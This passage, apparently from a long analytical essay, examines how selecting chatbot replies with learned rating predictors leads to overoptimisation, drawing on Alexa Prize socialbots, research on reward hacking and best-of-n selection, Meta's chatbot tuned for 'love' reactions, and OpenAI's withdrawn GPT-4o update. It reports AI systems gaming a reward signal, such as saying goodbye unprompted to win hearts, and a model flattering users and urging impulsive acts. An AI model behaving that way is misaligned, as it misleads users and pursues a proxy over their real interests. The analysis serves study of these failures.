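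The 0.35 comes from Amazon's predictor, where it measured correlation across conversations. The correlation across candidate replies to the same message can be much lower. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared a language model's scores for four responses to each of 5,000 prompts with the dataset's reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, because most of the variation in both sets of scores came from differences between prompts.

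These results also provide a rough test of the normal model. With r at 0.27, the model predicts that picking the top-scored response will achieve 27% of the possible gain, and it achieved 21%. The prediction is somewhat high here, but far closer than the 47% predicted from the overall correlation of 0.47. The responses came from several different systems, so this case is more like a socialbot's competing modules than most research of this kind.

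Landesberg also found that the judge gave two responses to the same prompt identical scores about two-thirds of the time, which left the choice to chance. When it compared two responses directly instead of scoring each one separately, it achieved 61% of the possible gain, up from 21%. (Some of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made both figures higher.)

A scorer that only answers yes or no has many more ties. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for this case:

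chance of a good pick = [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] × a + (1 − q)ⁿ × b

Here q is the share of candidates that get a "yes", a is the share of "yes" candidates that are actually good, and b is the share of "no" candidates that are actually good. The counts estimated earlier for Amazon's "interesting" evaluator give q = 4%, a = 38% and b = 15%. With five independent candidates, the chance of an interesting reply would rise from 16% to 19%, and with fifteen it would rise to 25%. Adding more candidates would keep raising the chance toward a limit of 38%.

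### Calibration and disappointment

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the gap between a chosen option's estimated value and its actual value. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and someone estimates their values with errors that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so the chosen option will be worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average, even though no single estimate was biased. With 30 options, the gap is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

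A chosen option can fall short of its estimate and still be the best one available. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that paper, report simulations of three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. When that distance equals one standard deviation of the errors, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, but it is the best of the three 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick.

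In the normal model, a predictor whose score is the real value plus noise would greatly overestimate the reply it selects. If its scores have a correlation of 0.35 with real value, the noise has a standard deviation 2.7 times that of real value. The top-scored of five candidates would then have a score 3.3 standard deviations of real value above average, but its real value would be only 0.41 standard deviations above average.

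The remedy is to shrink every score towards the average. Here the right factor is r², or 0.12, which reduces the predicted 3.3 to 0.41. The predictor is then calibrated, meaning that replies with the same predicted value have that real value on average. Smith and Winkler recommend a general version of this correction, using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand about the options.

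When a predictor is calibrated, the reply it scores highest need not be rated lower than predicted on average, because the predictions already allow for chance errors that raise a reply's score. Alana's team trained its neural ranker to minimise squared error, which pushes a model towards calibration, but nothing calibrated the team's hand-weighted formula.

A predictor's calibration holds only on average, and only for data like its training data. A predictor could be calibrated over all conversations and still overrate jokes told to bored users. One that gave every reply the average rating would also be calibrated, but it couldn't rank replies.

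When every candidate's score is equally noisy, shrinking the scores leaves their order unchanged, so it reduces the overestimate of the chosen reply's rating without changing which reply the socialbot gives. The order can change when some scores are noisier than others, as a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates with boxes of coins.

Suppose a socialbot has five candidate replies. One comes from an old module with plenty of ratings, and the predictor correctly values it at 3.6. The other four come from new modules and are each worth 3.4, but the predictor's errors for them have a standard deviation of 0.5. At least one of the four will get a prediction above 3.6 about 82% of the time, so the ranker will pick a worse reply slightly more often than random choice would. If the predictor shrank its noisy predictions to the new modules' average of 3.4, the ranker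 would pick the best reply every time.

### Errors that make replies worse

Real value can also fall because of the kind of error the predictor makes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that with normally distributed noise, real value must keep rising as the predicted score rises. In their experiments it rose and then fell, so normally distributed noise alone could not explain the result.

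One possibility is that the errors have heavier tails than real value, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extremely good replies. Alana's hand-weighted formula, with its large reward for matching names, might have produced errors like this. Suppose a user says they like Freddie Mercury, Brian May and Roger Taylor, and NewsBot offers this:

"A photograph signed by Freddie Mercury, Brian May and Roger Taylor has sold at an auction in Leeds."

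If the formula counts each matching name, the news item gets 9 points for names alone, far more than a question about the user's favorite song by the band gets.

To add a crude version of such errors to the normal model, suppose one candidate in 100 is faulty. The ranker always chooses it because its score is so high, but its real value is two standard deviations below average. The other 99 follow the normal model with r = 0.35.

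| Candidates | Chance that at least one is faulty | Average real value of the reply picked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.29 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.31 |
| 15 | 14% | 0.24 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.95 |

Ranking helps when there are few candidates, because the winner is usually an ordinary one. Beyond about eight candidates, the growing risk of a faulty one outweighs the benefit of a wider choice, and by 32 the ranker does worse than a random pick. The winning score keeps rising throughout, which makes this overoptimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selection can only return something the system could already produce, so finding a rare flaw depends on how rare it is and how many candidates there are.

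The result also depends on the faulty replies being bad. If they were of average quality, the gain would peak at about 0.53 with 20 to 30 candidates and then fall towards zero, but not below it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally that if the errors are independent of real value and have sufficiently heavier tails, real value returns to its starting level as the selection threshold rises. If the tails are light enough and real value has no upper limit, real value keeps rising. For tails in between, either outcome is possible. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with some heavy-tailed errors, real value and score are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options.

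Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two publicly available reward models, which are trained to predict which responses people prefer. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. Restricting a learned rating predictor's output to between 1 and 5 also limits the size of its errors, but an error of half a point can still be much larger than the real difference in value between candidates for the same turn, which may be only a few hundredths of a point.

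A second kind of harmful error comes from a feature that accompanies good ratings without causing them. Consider this reply:

"I've really enjoyed talking with you."

Socialbots make closing remarks mostly at the end of long, friendly conversations, so a predictor trained on conversation ratings will score them highly. For example, a user says they like hiking on the third turn of a new conversation. The ranker picks a closing remark over "Where do you like to hike?", and the user takes it as a goodbye.

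The predictor correctly associated the farewell with high ratings, and may even have been perfectly calibrated on the stored conversations. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be long, a predictor may learn to score long answers higher, and selection will then produce longer answers that aren't better. Selecting for a harmless feature wastes some of the possible gain, but real value falls when the feature does damage or displaces something useful, as the farewell does.

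Errors can also arise because a candidate is unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the logged replies had 5 to 30 words, and each extra word went with a rating 0.01 points higher. The team then adds a module that reads out encyclopedia entries, and after a user mentions their beagle, the module proposes 150 words beginning:

"The beagle is a breed of small scent hound, developed primarily for hunting hare."

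A linear predictor will score a reply that takes about a minute to hear 1.2 points above a 30-word reply. Gao and colleagues report seeing systems they had optimised against such predictors give very long answers when short ones would have been better. They think errors on unfamiliar outputs were the main cause of the fall in real value in their main experiments. Alana's team avoided this problem in 2018 by not using its old ranker on replies from new bots.

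### Measured curves for best-of-n selection

In research on language models, generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest score is called best-of-n selection. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure in detail how it affects real value. Paying people to judge thousands of responses would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the real value. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its judgements, used these to pick responses, and looked up the large model's scores for those responses.

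They plotted the results against a measure of how far selection changes a system's output, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the system gives after selection, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, and then averages these logarithms. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n selection,

KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.81 nats for five candidates and 1.77 for fifteen, which correspond to making the chosen responses about 2.2 and 5.9 times as likely. If d is the square root of the divergence, the curves for real value have the form

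real gain = d × (α − βd)

α and β depend on the predictor. Real gain rises until d = α/(2β), then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it also fit results for up to 60,000. Larger predictors and more training data gave better results, while predictors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

A socialbot with five to fifteen candidates would be near the start of such a curve. If the peak came at 1,000 candidates, for example, five would give 60% of the maximum gain and fifteen would give 80%. So too many candidates are less likely to cause a socialbot problems than a predictor that is wrong about ordinary candidates.

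Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for the divergence is only an upper bound. Gao and colleagues, like others at the time, treated it as exact. If a system has only two possible responses, each with a probability of one half, the divergence cannot exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), however many responses it generates. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that the system rarely produces the same one twice.

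Even the corrected bound applies to socialbots only by analogy, because it assumes that all n candidates are independent draws from the same source. A socialbot's candidates come from different modules, and their number changes from turn to turn. Many modules give a fixed reply to a given remark, so there may be no randomness. Suppose five modules each offer one fixed reply. A ranker that always picks the same one makes that reply five times as likely as it would be under random choice, a shift of log 5, or 1.61 nats, which is about twice the bound.

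Whatever the source of the candidates, the squared error of the picked reply can't exceed the sum of the squared errors of all n candidates, which is n times their average. A predictor with a low RMSE on all candidates can still have a much higher RMSE on the replies it picks, but at most √n times as high, which is 2.2 times for five candidates and 3.9 times for fifteen.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that when the only limit on the predictor's errors is on their average size, best-of-n selection can start to do harm once n passes a threshold. They also show that the outcome depends on how often the system produces good responses. A lack of good responses is a familiar problem for socialbots, and Athena's team found no good candidate on 19% of turns.

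Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe how real value can improve throughout as n grows, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. They claim to prove that this curve changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of real value. The claim holds when real value changes direction at most once as the score increases, but it is too general, because if real value rises and falls repeatedly, the curve can too. The possibility of decline from the start matters most for socialbots, because having only a few candidates doesn't protect against it.

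Recent work confirms that the effect of choosing the top-scored reply depends heavily on the type of prediction error. In synthetic tests, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) found that this was the best rule while the score matched real value, but that it failed badly as soon as the score could be exploited. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. Lowering the scores of responses unlike the training data kept accuracy rising as candidates were added.

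Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much more data would help. Their theory limits the gain to a quantity proportional to

√(smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the predictor and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the effect of M by training predictors on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and choosing among up to 8,192 responses. The highest real gain fitted the square root of log M very well, with an R² of 0.992 for their smallest predictor. But log M without the square root did almost as well (0.990), so the experiment mainly shows that returns diminish quickly. By the theoretical formula, 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 40%.

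For five candidates, the same theory limits the gain to √(2 × 0.81), or 1.27 standard deviations of real value. Under the normal model, a perfect predictor gains 1.16 standard deviations, just below this limit. All of these experiments used a larger model's scores or checkable answers as the real value, so none measured how users felt.

### Errors over a whole conversation

A socialbot ranks replies on every turn, so prediction errors add up over a conversation, and consistent errors add up faster than independent ones. Suppose each reply adds something to the final rating, and the predictor's error for each reply is independent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Some errors cancel, so the standard deviation of the total error over k turns grows as the square root of k. Over 12 turns it is 0.1 × √12, or about 0.35 points. If the predictor instead overrates every reply by 0.1 points,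 the errors don't cancel, and the total error grows in proportion to k, reaching 1.2 points after 12 turns.

Choosing the top-scored reply can turn random prediction errors into a consistent overestimate. Suppose each turn has five equally good candidates, and their errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The top-scored candidate's error then averages 0.116. Over 12 turns, these errors add up to a predicted rating 1.4 points higher than the one the user will give. The user is no worse off, since the candidates were equally good, but a team that judged its ranker by predicted ratings would think it had made a large improvement.

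A shared bias is harmful when it keeps favouring worse replies. If a predictor overrates questions, for instance, the ranker may ask one on every turn. One question does little harm, but the twelfth in a row may feel like an interrogation. The combined harm is greater than the sum of the individual errors, because each repetition makes the next one worse. A ranker that reads only the last few utterances, as several of these did, can't detect the whole pattern.

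Real gains can also add up over a conversation. If candidates for one turn differ in their effect on the final rating by a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the gain of 0.41 standard deviations is worth 0.04 points per turn, or about 0.5 over 12 turns. That is nearly four times the improvement in Athena's live test, although Athena's ranker was compared with sensible rules, not random choice. The assumptions behind the 0.5-point estimate are probably generous too, and one bad reply can end the conversation early.

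### Retraining on the ranker's own conversations

Teams hoped to keep improving their rankers by retraining them on new conversations. But users had rated only conversations made of replies the old ranker chose, so retraining corrects some of its mistakes more than others.

Suppose jokes lead to an average rating of 3.6 and questions about the user's life to 3.7. The predictor estimates 3.8 for jokes and 3.4 for questions, so the ranker picks jokes whenever both are available. Retraining on the new ratings corrects the estimate for jokes to 3.6. The ranker still picks jokes, because 3.6 is higher than 3.4, so no new ratings arrive to correct the estimate for questions. The socialbot keeps giving the lower-rated kind of reply, even though the predictor is now accurate for every reply the socialbot gives.

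MILABOT's importance weights wouldn't solve this, because no weight can make up for replies that the old ranker never chose.

Even the overrating of jokes may be hard to correct when the only labels are ratings of whole conversations. If the ranker favours jokes so strongly that every conversation contains some, the average rating of conversations with jokes is the socialbot's overall average, so the ratings can't be used to tell whether jokes help or hurt. Retraining may then attribute the effect of anything else that changed that month to the jokes.

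Gao and colleagues offer a more hopeful calculation, though for reinforcement learning rather than best-of-n selection. If a team divides its training into k rounds and trains a new predictor on fresh human judgements in each, the final real gain should increase by βd log k. With four rounds, that is 1.39βd. The extra gain comes from correcting errors that appear as the system's output changes, while the loss from ordinary noise stays the same. The calculation assumes that α and β don't change between rounds, which they did not test. It also relies on comparisons of different responses to the same prompt, which user ratings don't provide.

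The direct solution is to choose some replies at random, so that users sometimes see the ones the predictor underrates. But reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 3,500 conversations with questions. If the team reserved 5% of its traffic for these, it would need 70,000 rated conversations in total.

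## What happened when chatbots were tuned to user ratings

In tests with real users, Alana's and MILABOT's learned rankers showed no reliable gain, and Athena's showed a modest one. Amazon, however, concluded after the first round that teams with a good way of selecting replies had gained significantly in both ratings and conversation length.

### Amazon's case for selection models

Ram and colleagues reached this conclusion by comparing each 2017 socialbot's technical design with its ratings. They give no figures, don't define a "strong" selection model and don't list the teams that had one. They also don't say whether the people judging the designs already knew the ratings. Knowing them would have made it easy to see strengths in the designs of successful teams.

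Only 15 socialbots took part, so a correlation must exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also drew conclusions about at least five parts of a socialbot: language understanding, dialogue management, reply generation, user experience and ranking. If none of the five had mattered and Amazon had tested each separately, the chance that at least one appeared statistically significant would still have been more than one in five.

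Ram and colleagues add that all the top socialbots had strong language understanding, dialogue management and user experience, and that a strong ranker didn't make up for weaknesses in language understanding and dialogue management. The teams with the best rankers may therefore have been the best teams overall.

The researchers report no controlled comparison, such as a test of one socialbot with and without its ranker. They also count hand-written rules as a ranking strategy, so even if they are right that selection matters, it doesn't follow that a learned ranker beats a rule-based one.

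### How the winners chose their replies

Neither of the first two winners appears to have used a ranker trained on ratings. *Sounding Board* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes how the 2017 winner chose what to do on each turn. The bot first checked whether the user was starting something new, such as asking for a topic. If not, it followed rules for the current state of the conversation. In both cases it looked for a miniskill that fitted the user's intent and topic, then picked content the user hadn't heard. When one user chose Superman, the bot raised the question of whether Clark Kent's eye doctor knew his secret, gave a fact about the actor Henry Cavill, and moved on to a Superman film.

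Gunrock, the 2018 winner, also relied on rules. According to *Gunrock* (Yu, Cohn and colleagues, 2019), the bot split a long remark into segments, used heuristics to pick the most important one, and passed it to one of 11 topic modules. A remark about having just finished reading Harry Potter would go to the books module. Each module had a fixed set of conversation states and rules for moving between them. Gunrock then chose at random among several hand-written wordings for each state, avoiding those it had already used.

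*Gunrock*, the team's competition paper by Chen, Yu and colleagues, describes repeatedly improving the Gunrock socialbot with data from large numbers of conversations. The socialbot had more than 40,000 conversations in the semifinals alone. The designers used such data to find the most common user responses and write ways of handling them, so people decided how the data changed the socialbot's behaviour.

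User ratings are easy to misread. Yu and colleagues found that users who told Gunrock they had a pet gave ratings about 0.15 points higher than those who said they didn't. They took this as support for mixing facts with personal questions, but noted that pet owners might be friendlier to a socialbot. Whichever explanation is right, a ranker trained on the same ratings could learn to favour replies about pets.

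The final placings don't show an advantage for learned rankers. Fang lists Alana, Alquist and Sounding Board as the 2017 finalists. Alana and MILABOT both had rankers trained on ratings, but Alana came third and MILABOT didn't reach the final. Alana's success isn't strong evidence for learned rankers, because at least one of the two would have reached the final 37% of the time if the three places had gone to socialbots at random. In 2018 the finalists were Alana, Alquist and Gunrock, and Alana had used a fixed priority list in the semifinals. SlugBot and Eve, whose rankers used hand-picked features, didn't reach the final. Socialbots didn't need a learned ranker to win, though two rounds are too few to show that having one was a handicap.

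Comparing ratings from different years isn't enough to tell whether a ranker improved a socialbot, because users' expectations also change. Sounding Board averaged 3.65 in late 2017, and Gunrock averaged the same in early 2019. But during the 2018 finals period, Amazon sent a small share of users to Sounding Board with updated content, and Khatri and colleagues report that users rated all three of that year's finalists higher, the best by more than 5%. A team whose ratings stayed level after it added a ranker might therefore have improved its socialbot without knowing it.

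### Games, quizzes and changes of subject

People can overoptimise a measure without a learned model, as some 2017 teams did by adding games and quizzes that Amazon later banned. Amazon gave teams their own ratings every day and an anonymous leaderboard of average results for all the socialbots. The games and quizzes led to two jumps in conversation length, which Khatri and colleagues date to the end of the semifinals and the last week of September. The first jump came just before user ratings decided two of the three finalists.

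A quiz lengthens a conversation almost automatically, since ten questions bring ten answers. Khatri and colleagues don't report how much ratings rose, and nothing they publish suggests that users disliked the games. This failure therefore differs from a ranker choosing replies that users don't want. Users may have enjoyed the games, but Amazon wanted research on open-ended conversation and got trivia. The rating question couldn't distinguish a good quiz from a good open-ended conversation, because someone who had enjoyed either could honestly answer that they would like to speak with the socialbot again.

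Conversations grew longer despite the ban, averaging 12.6 turns at the end of the 2018 semifinals, up from 10.1 at the same stage in 2017.

Amazon's second complaint was that socialbots changed the subject. They were good at some topics, such as films, and tended to steer users towards them. Khatri and colleagues found that many teams had their socialbots move quickly to topics with little or no connection to what the user was discussing, "to the detriment of customer satisfaction".

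Ratings may have given designers a reason to steer people towards films. In the last phase of the 2017 competition, Amazon's daily reports to teams included average ratings by topic. Conversations about films and television averaged 3.48 that year, against 2.14 for the arts. The higher average came largely from people who were willing to talk about films, though, and someone who wants to discuss a painting may not enjoy being asked about a film instead.

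The evidence that switching topics caused the dissatisfaction is only correlational. A socialbot often changes the subject because it has misunderstood the user or has nothing more to offer, and either problem could lower the rating by itself. Fang and colleagues compared Sounding Board conversations of 36 to 50 turns. Users were engaged in 62.5% of the topics in conversations rated 5, compared with 28.6% in those rated 1 or 2. The average number of engaging topics was nearly the same, at 4.2 and 4.1. Dividing these numbers by the percentages suggests that the highly rated conversations covered about 7 topics and the poorly rated ones about 14. However, the poorly rated conversations stayed on a topic for almost as long on average (3.8 turns against 4.0), which doesn't fit such a large difference in the number of topics.

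The socialbots' designers, not learned rankers, produced the quizzes and the abrupt changes of subject. These cases show how pressure to raise a score can affect a socialbot's design, but they aren't errors by a rating predictor.

### When a learned model made the choice

Iris, Emory University's 2018 socialbot, is the closest case of a learned model choosing topics. Its team trained a model to predict which topic a user would want to discuss next, and found it more accurate than suggesting popular topics at random. Khatri and colleagues cite the team's small live study in support of personalised suggestions. The table gives the average ratings, with the number of users in brackets. The last row combines the two above it.

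| Users | With personalised suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| New | 3.22 (2,161) | 3.65 (178) |
| Returning | 4.02 (360) | 2.80 (52) |
| All | 3.33 (2,521) | 3.46 (230) |

Returning users gave much higher ratings with personalised suggestions, but new users gave lower ones, and the overall average was slightly lower. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4, the differences for returning and new users are unlikely to be due to chance, but the overall difference could be.

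The model had more information about returning users, which might explain their higher ratings but not why new users were less happy than those who got no personalised suggestions. Khatri and colleagues don't say whether the team assigned people at random or ran both versions over the same days, so the two versions may also have had different kinds of users. Better predictions of which topic a user will accept evidently don't guarantee better ratings.

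Among the rankers that chose individual replies, MILABOT's most clearly show a learned preference for one kind of reply. One policy favoured safe replies and another riskier ones, but neither gained a lasting advantage with users. Across five policies, the team's advance estimates of user ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with the average ratings in the first live test, but with so few policies this could easily be due to chance.

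### Meta's "love" reactions

Meta, which owns Facebook, later optimised a chatbot for a user signal much harder and with far more data. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reactions to Meta AI, a general-purpose chatbot built on a large language model. Users can press and hold a response to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, but they do so for only about one response in 1,000.

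The researchers chose hearts partly because people who left more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. After adjusting for factors such as how many prompts someone had sent on the first day, they found that a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of responses with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who leave hearts may already like the chatbot more.

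Han and colleagues trained a model called P[Love] to estimate the probability that a response would get a heart. The training set had a million responses, 100,000 of which had received one. Each label applied to a single response, unlike an Alexa Prize rating. A heart may still reflect earlier parts of the conversation, and the researchers noticed that users often left one to close a pleasant conversation.

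On new data, P[Love] ranked a response with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from what the user said, because a user who has just said thank you is more likely to leave a heart whatever the chatbot answers.

The researchers also scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had measured in live A/B tests. As with the socialbots, averaging removed most of the noise, and using the same prompts removed differences between situations. None of the ten versions had been trained directly to win hearts, so the test doesn't show how well P[Love] works once a chatbot has been optimised against it.

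Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to P[Love], which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave two other reward models the same weights, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The researchers tested the versions live, with users assigned at random and at least a million prompts per version.

| | Baseline (0) | Moderate (0.1) | Aggressive (0.3) |
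|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

(The P[Love], helpfulness and safety figures come from tests on stored prompts.)

The larger gain in hearts is convincing. The researchers calculated a 95% interval of about 19% to 37% for it, and just under 1% to 19% for the smaller gain. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers treated every prompt as independent even though one user can send many prompts and leave many hearts.

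P[Love] scores rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 10% and 28%. A larger rise in scores than in hearts would be expected if training exploits the predictor's errors. However, the intervals are wide enough that the difference may not be real. The scores also aren't true probabilities, because the training data contained 100 times as many hearts as normal use.

Ranking responses by P[Love] did increase the reaction it predicted, but it made conversations worse in other ways. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and in one conversation it did so repeatedly while the user typed gibberish. In another example, the reply "It was nice chatting with you" to a user's greeting had a high P[Love] score. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the chatbot reproduced the farewell without the pleasant conversation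 that usually came first.

Farewells can explain only a small part of the gain. If every extra "bye" had doubled a response's chance of a heart, the total would have risen by about 2%, rather than the actual 28%. Han and colleagues found that the most noticeable change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Response length hardly changed. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

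Both versions trained on P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions, since users gave hearts to messages that were a good place to end the conversation. A socialbot ranker trained on conversation length might instead learn to favor follow-up questions, because they keep the user talking.

The drop in helpfulness is harder to judge because Han and colleagues report it as 4% and 16%, and percentages mean little on a scale without a natural zero. If the scores follow the usual scale for models trained on pairs of responses, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer a typical baseline response to a typical response from the aggressive version about 56% of the time. That loss is noticeable, but much smaller than 16% suggests. The researchers judged the moderate version a healthy balance.

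They don't report whether the extra hearts brought people back. The 28% increase raised the rate of hearts only from 0.1% to 0.128% of responses. Even if hearts directly caused people to stay, the earlier association implies that this increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. A more cheerful chatbot might affect loyalty in other ways, for better or worse, but you couldn't tell which from the rate of hearts.

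### Can separate reactions teach a model to rank?

Han and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on feedback on individual responses can compare several responses to the same message, as a socialbot's ranker must.

Researchers took a public dataset in which people had chosen the better of two responses to the same prompt. From each pair they kept one response at random, labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if not, and trained a model on these single responses. In tests of choosing between two responses to the same prompt, its accuracy was only about 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs. The gap became very small with more than 100,000 examples.

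This is encouraging for a team that has only separate ratings, but the test left out the hardest part of the problem, which is that real ratings also depend on things that are the same for every candidate reply, such as the user's mood. Each label in the test came from comparing responses to the same prompt, so an easy prompt was no more likely than a hard one to have a response labelled 1.

### Choosing a reply and training a generator

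A socialbot's ranker could only pick from what its modules proposed, and its choices didn't change what they would offer next time.

Meta trained the generator itself. At each step it produced four responses to a prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta updated the generator to make responses like that one more likely. Because the next four responses came from the updated generator, repeating this can make a rare flaw common. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that always gets it picked. The picked response will then have the flaw about 0.4% of the time. If the generator learns to reproduce the picked responses exactly, that share rises to 1.6%, 6%, 23% and 64% over the next four rounds.

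Meta's farewells were far less frequent than that. The researchers penalised the generator for moving too far from its starting point, and the helpfulness and safety rewards also restrained it. If the baseline generator had written four independent responses each time, and a ranker had always picked one containing "bye" when it could, the share would have risen from 0.72% to about 2.8%, the same as in the aggressive version. A single round of selection can therefore raise a phrase's frequency as much as this training run did, provided that the candidates vary enough to include it.

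The larger difference is that training a generator can alter the tone of every response, as it did at Meta, while a ranker leaves hand-written replies as they are. A team can also switch off a ranker and keep its modules, but to undo a change to a generator it has to go back to an earlier version.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and had to begin withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

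The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledges that users sometimes favour agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

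This makes user feedback a likely contributor, but not the established cause. OpenAI called its assessment early, gave no figures, and didn't report training the same update without the thumbs signal. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

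An A/B test can show that a predictor misjudges what users will rate highly, but it can't show a fault in the ratings themselves, because the same users' approval is both the training signal and the test. If a 2017 team had A/B tested its socialbot with and without a quiz, a higher average rating would have counted in favour of the quiz. Amazon objected because it had looked at the content of the conversations.
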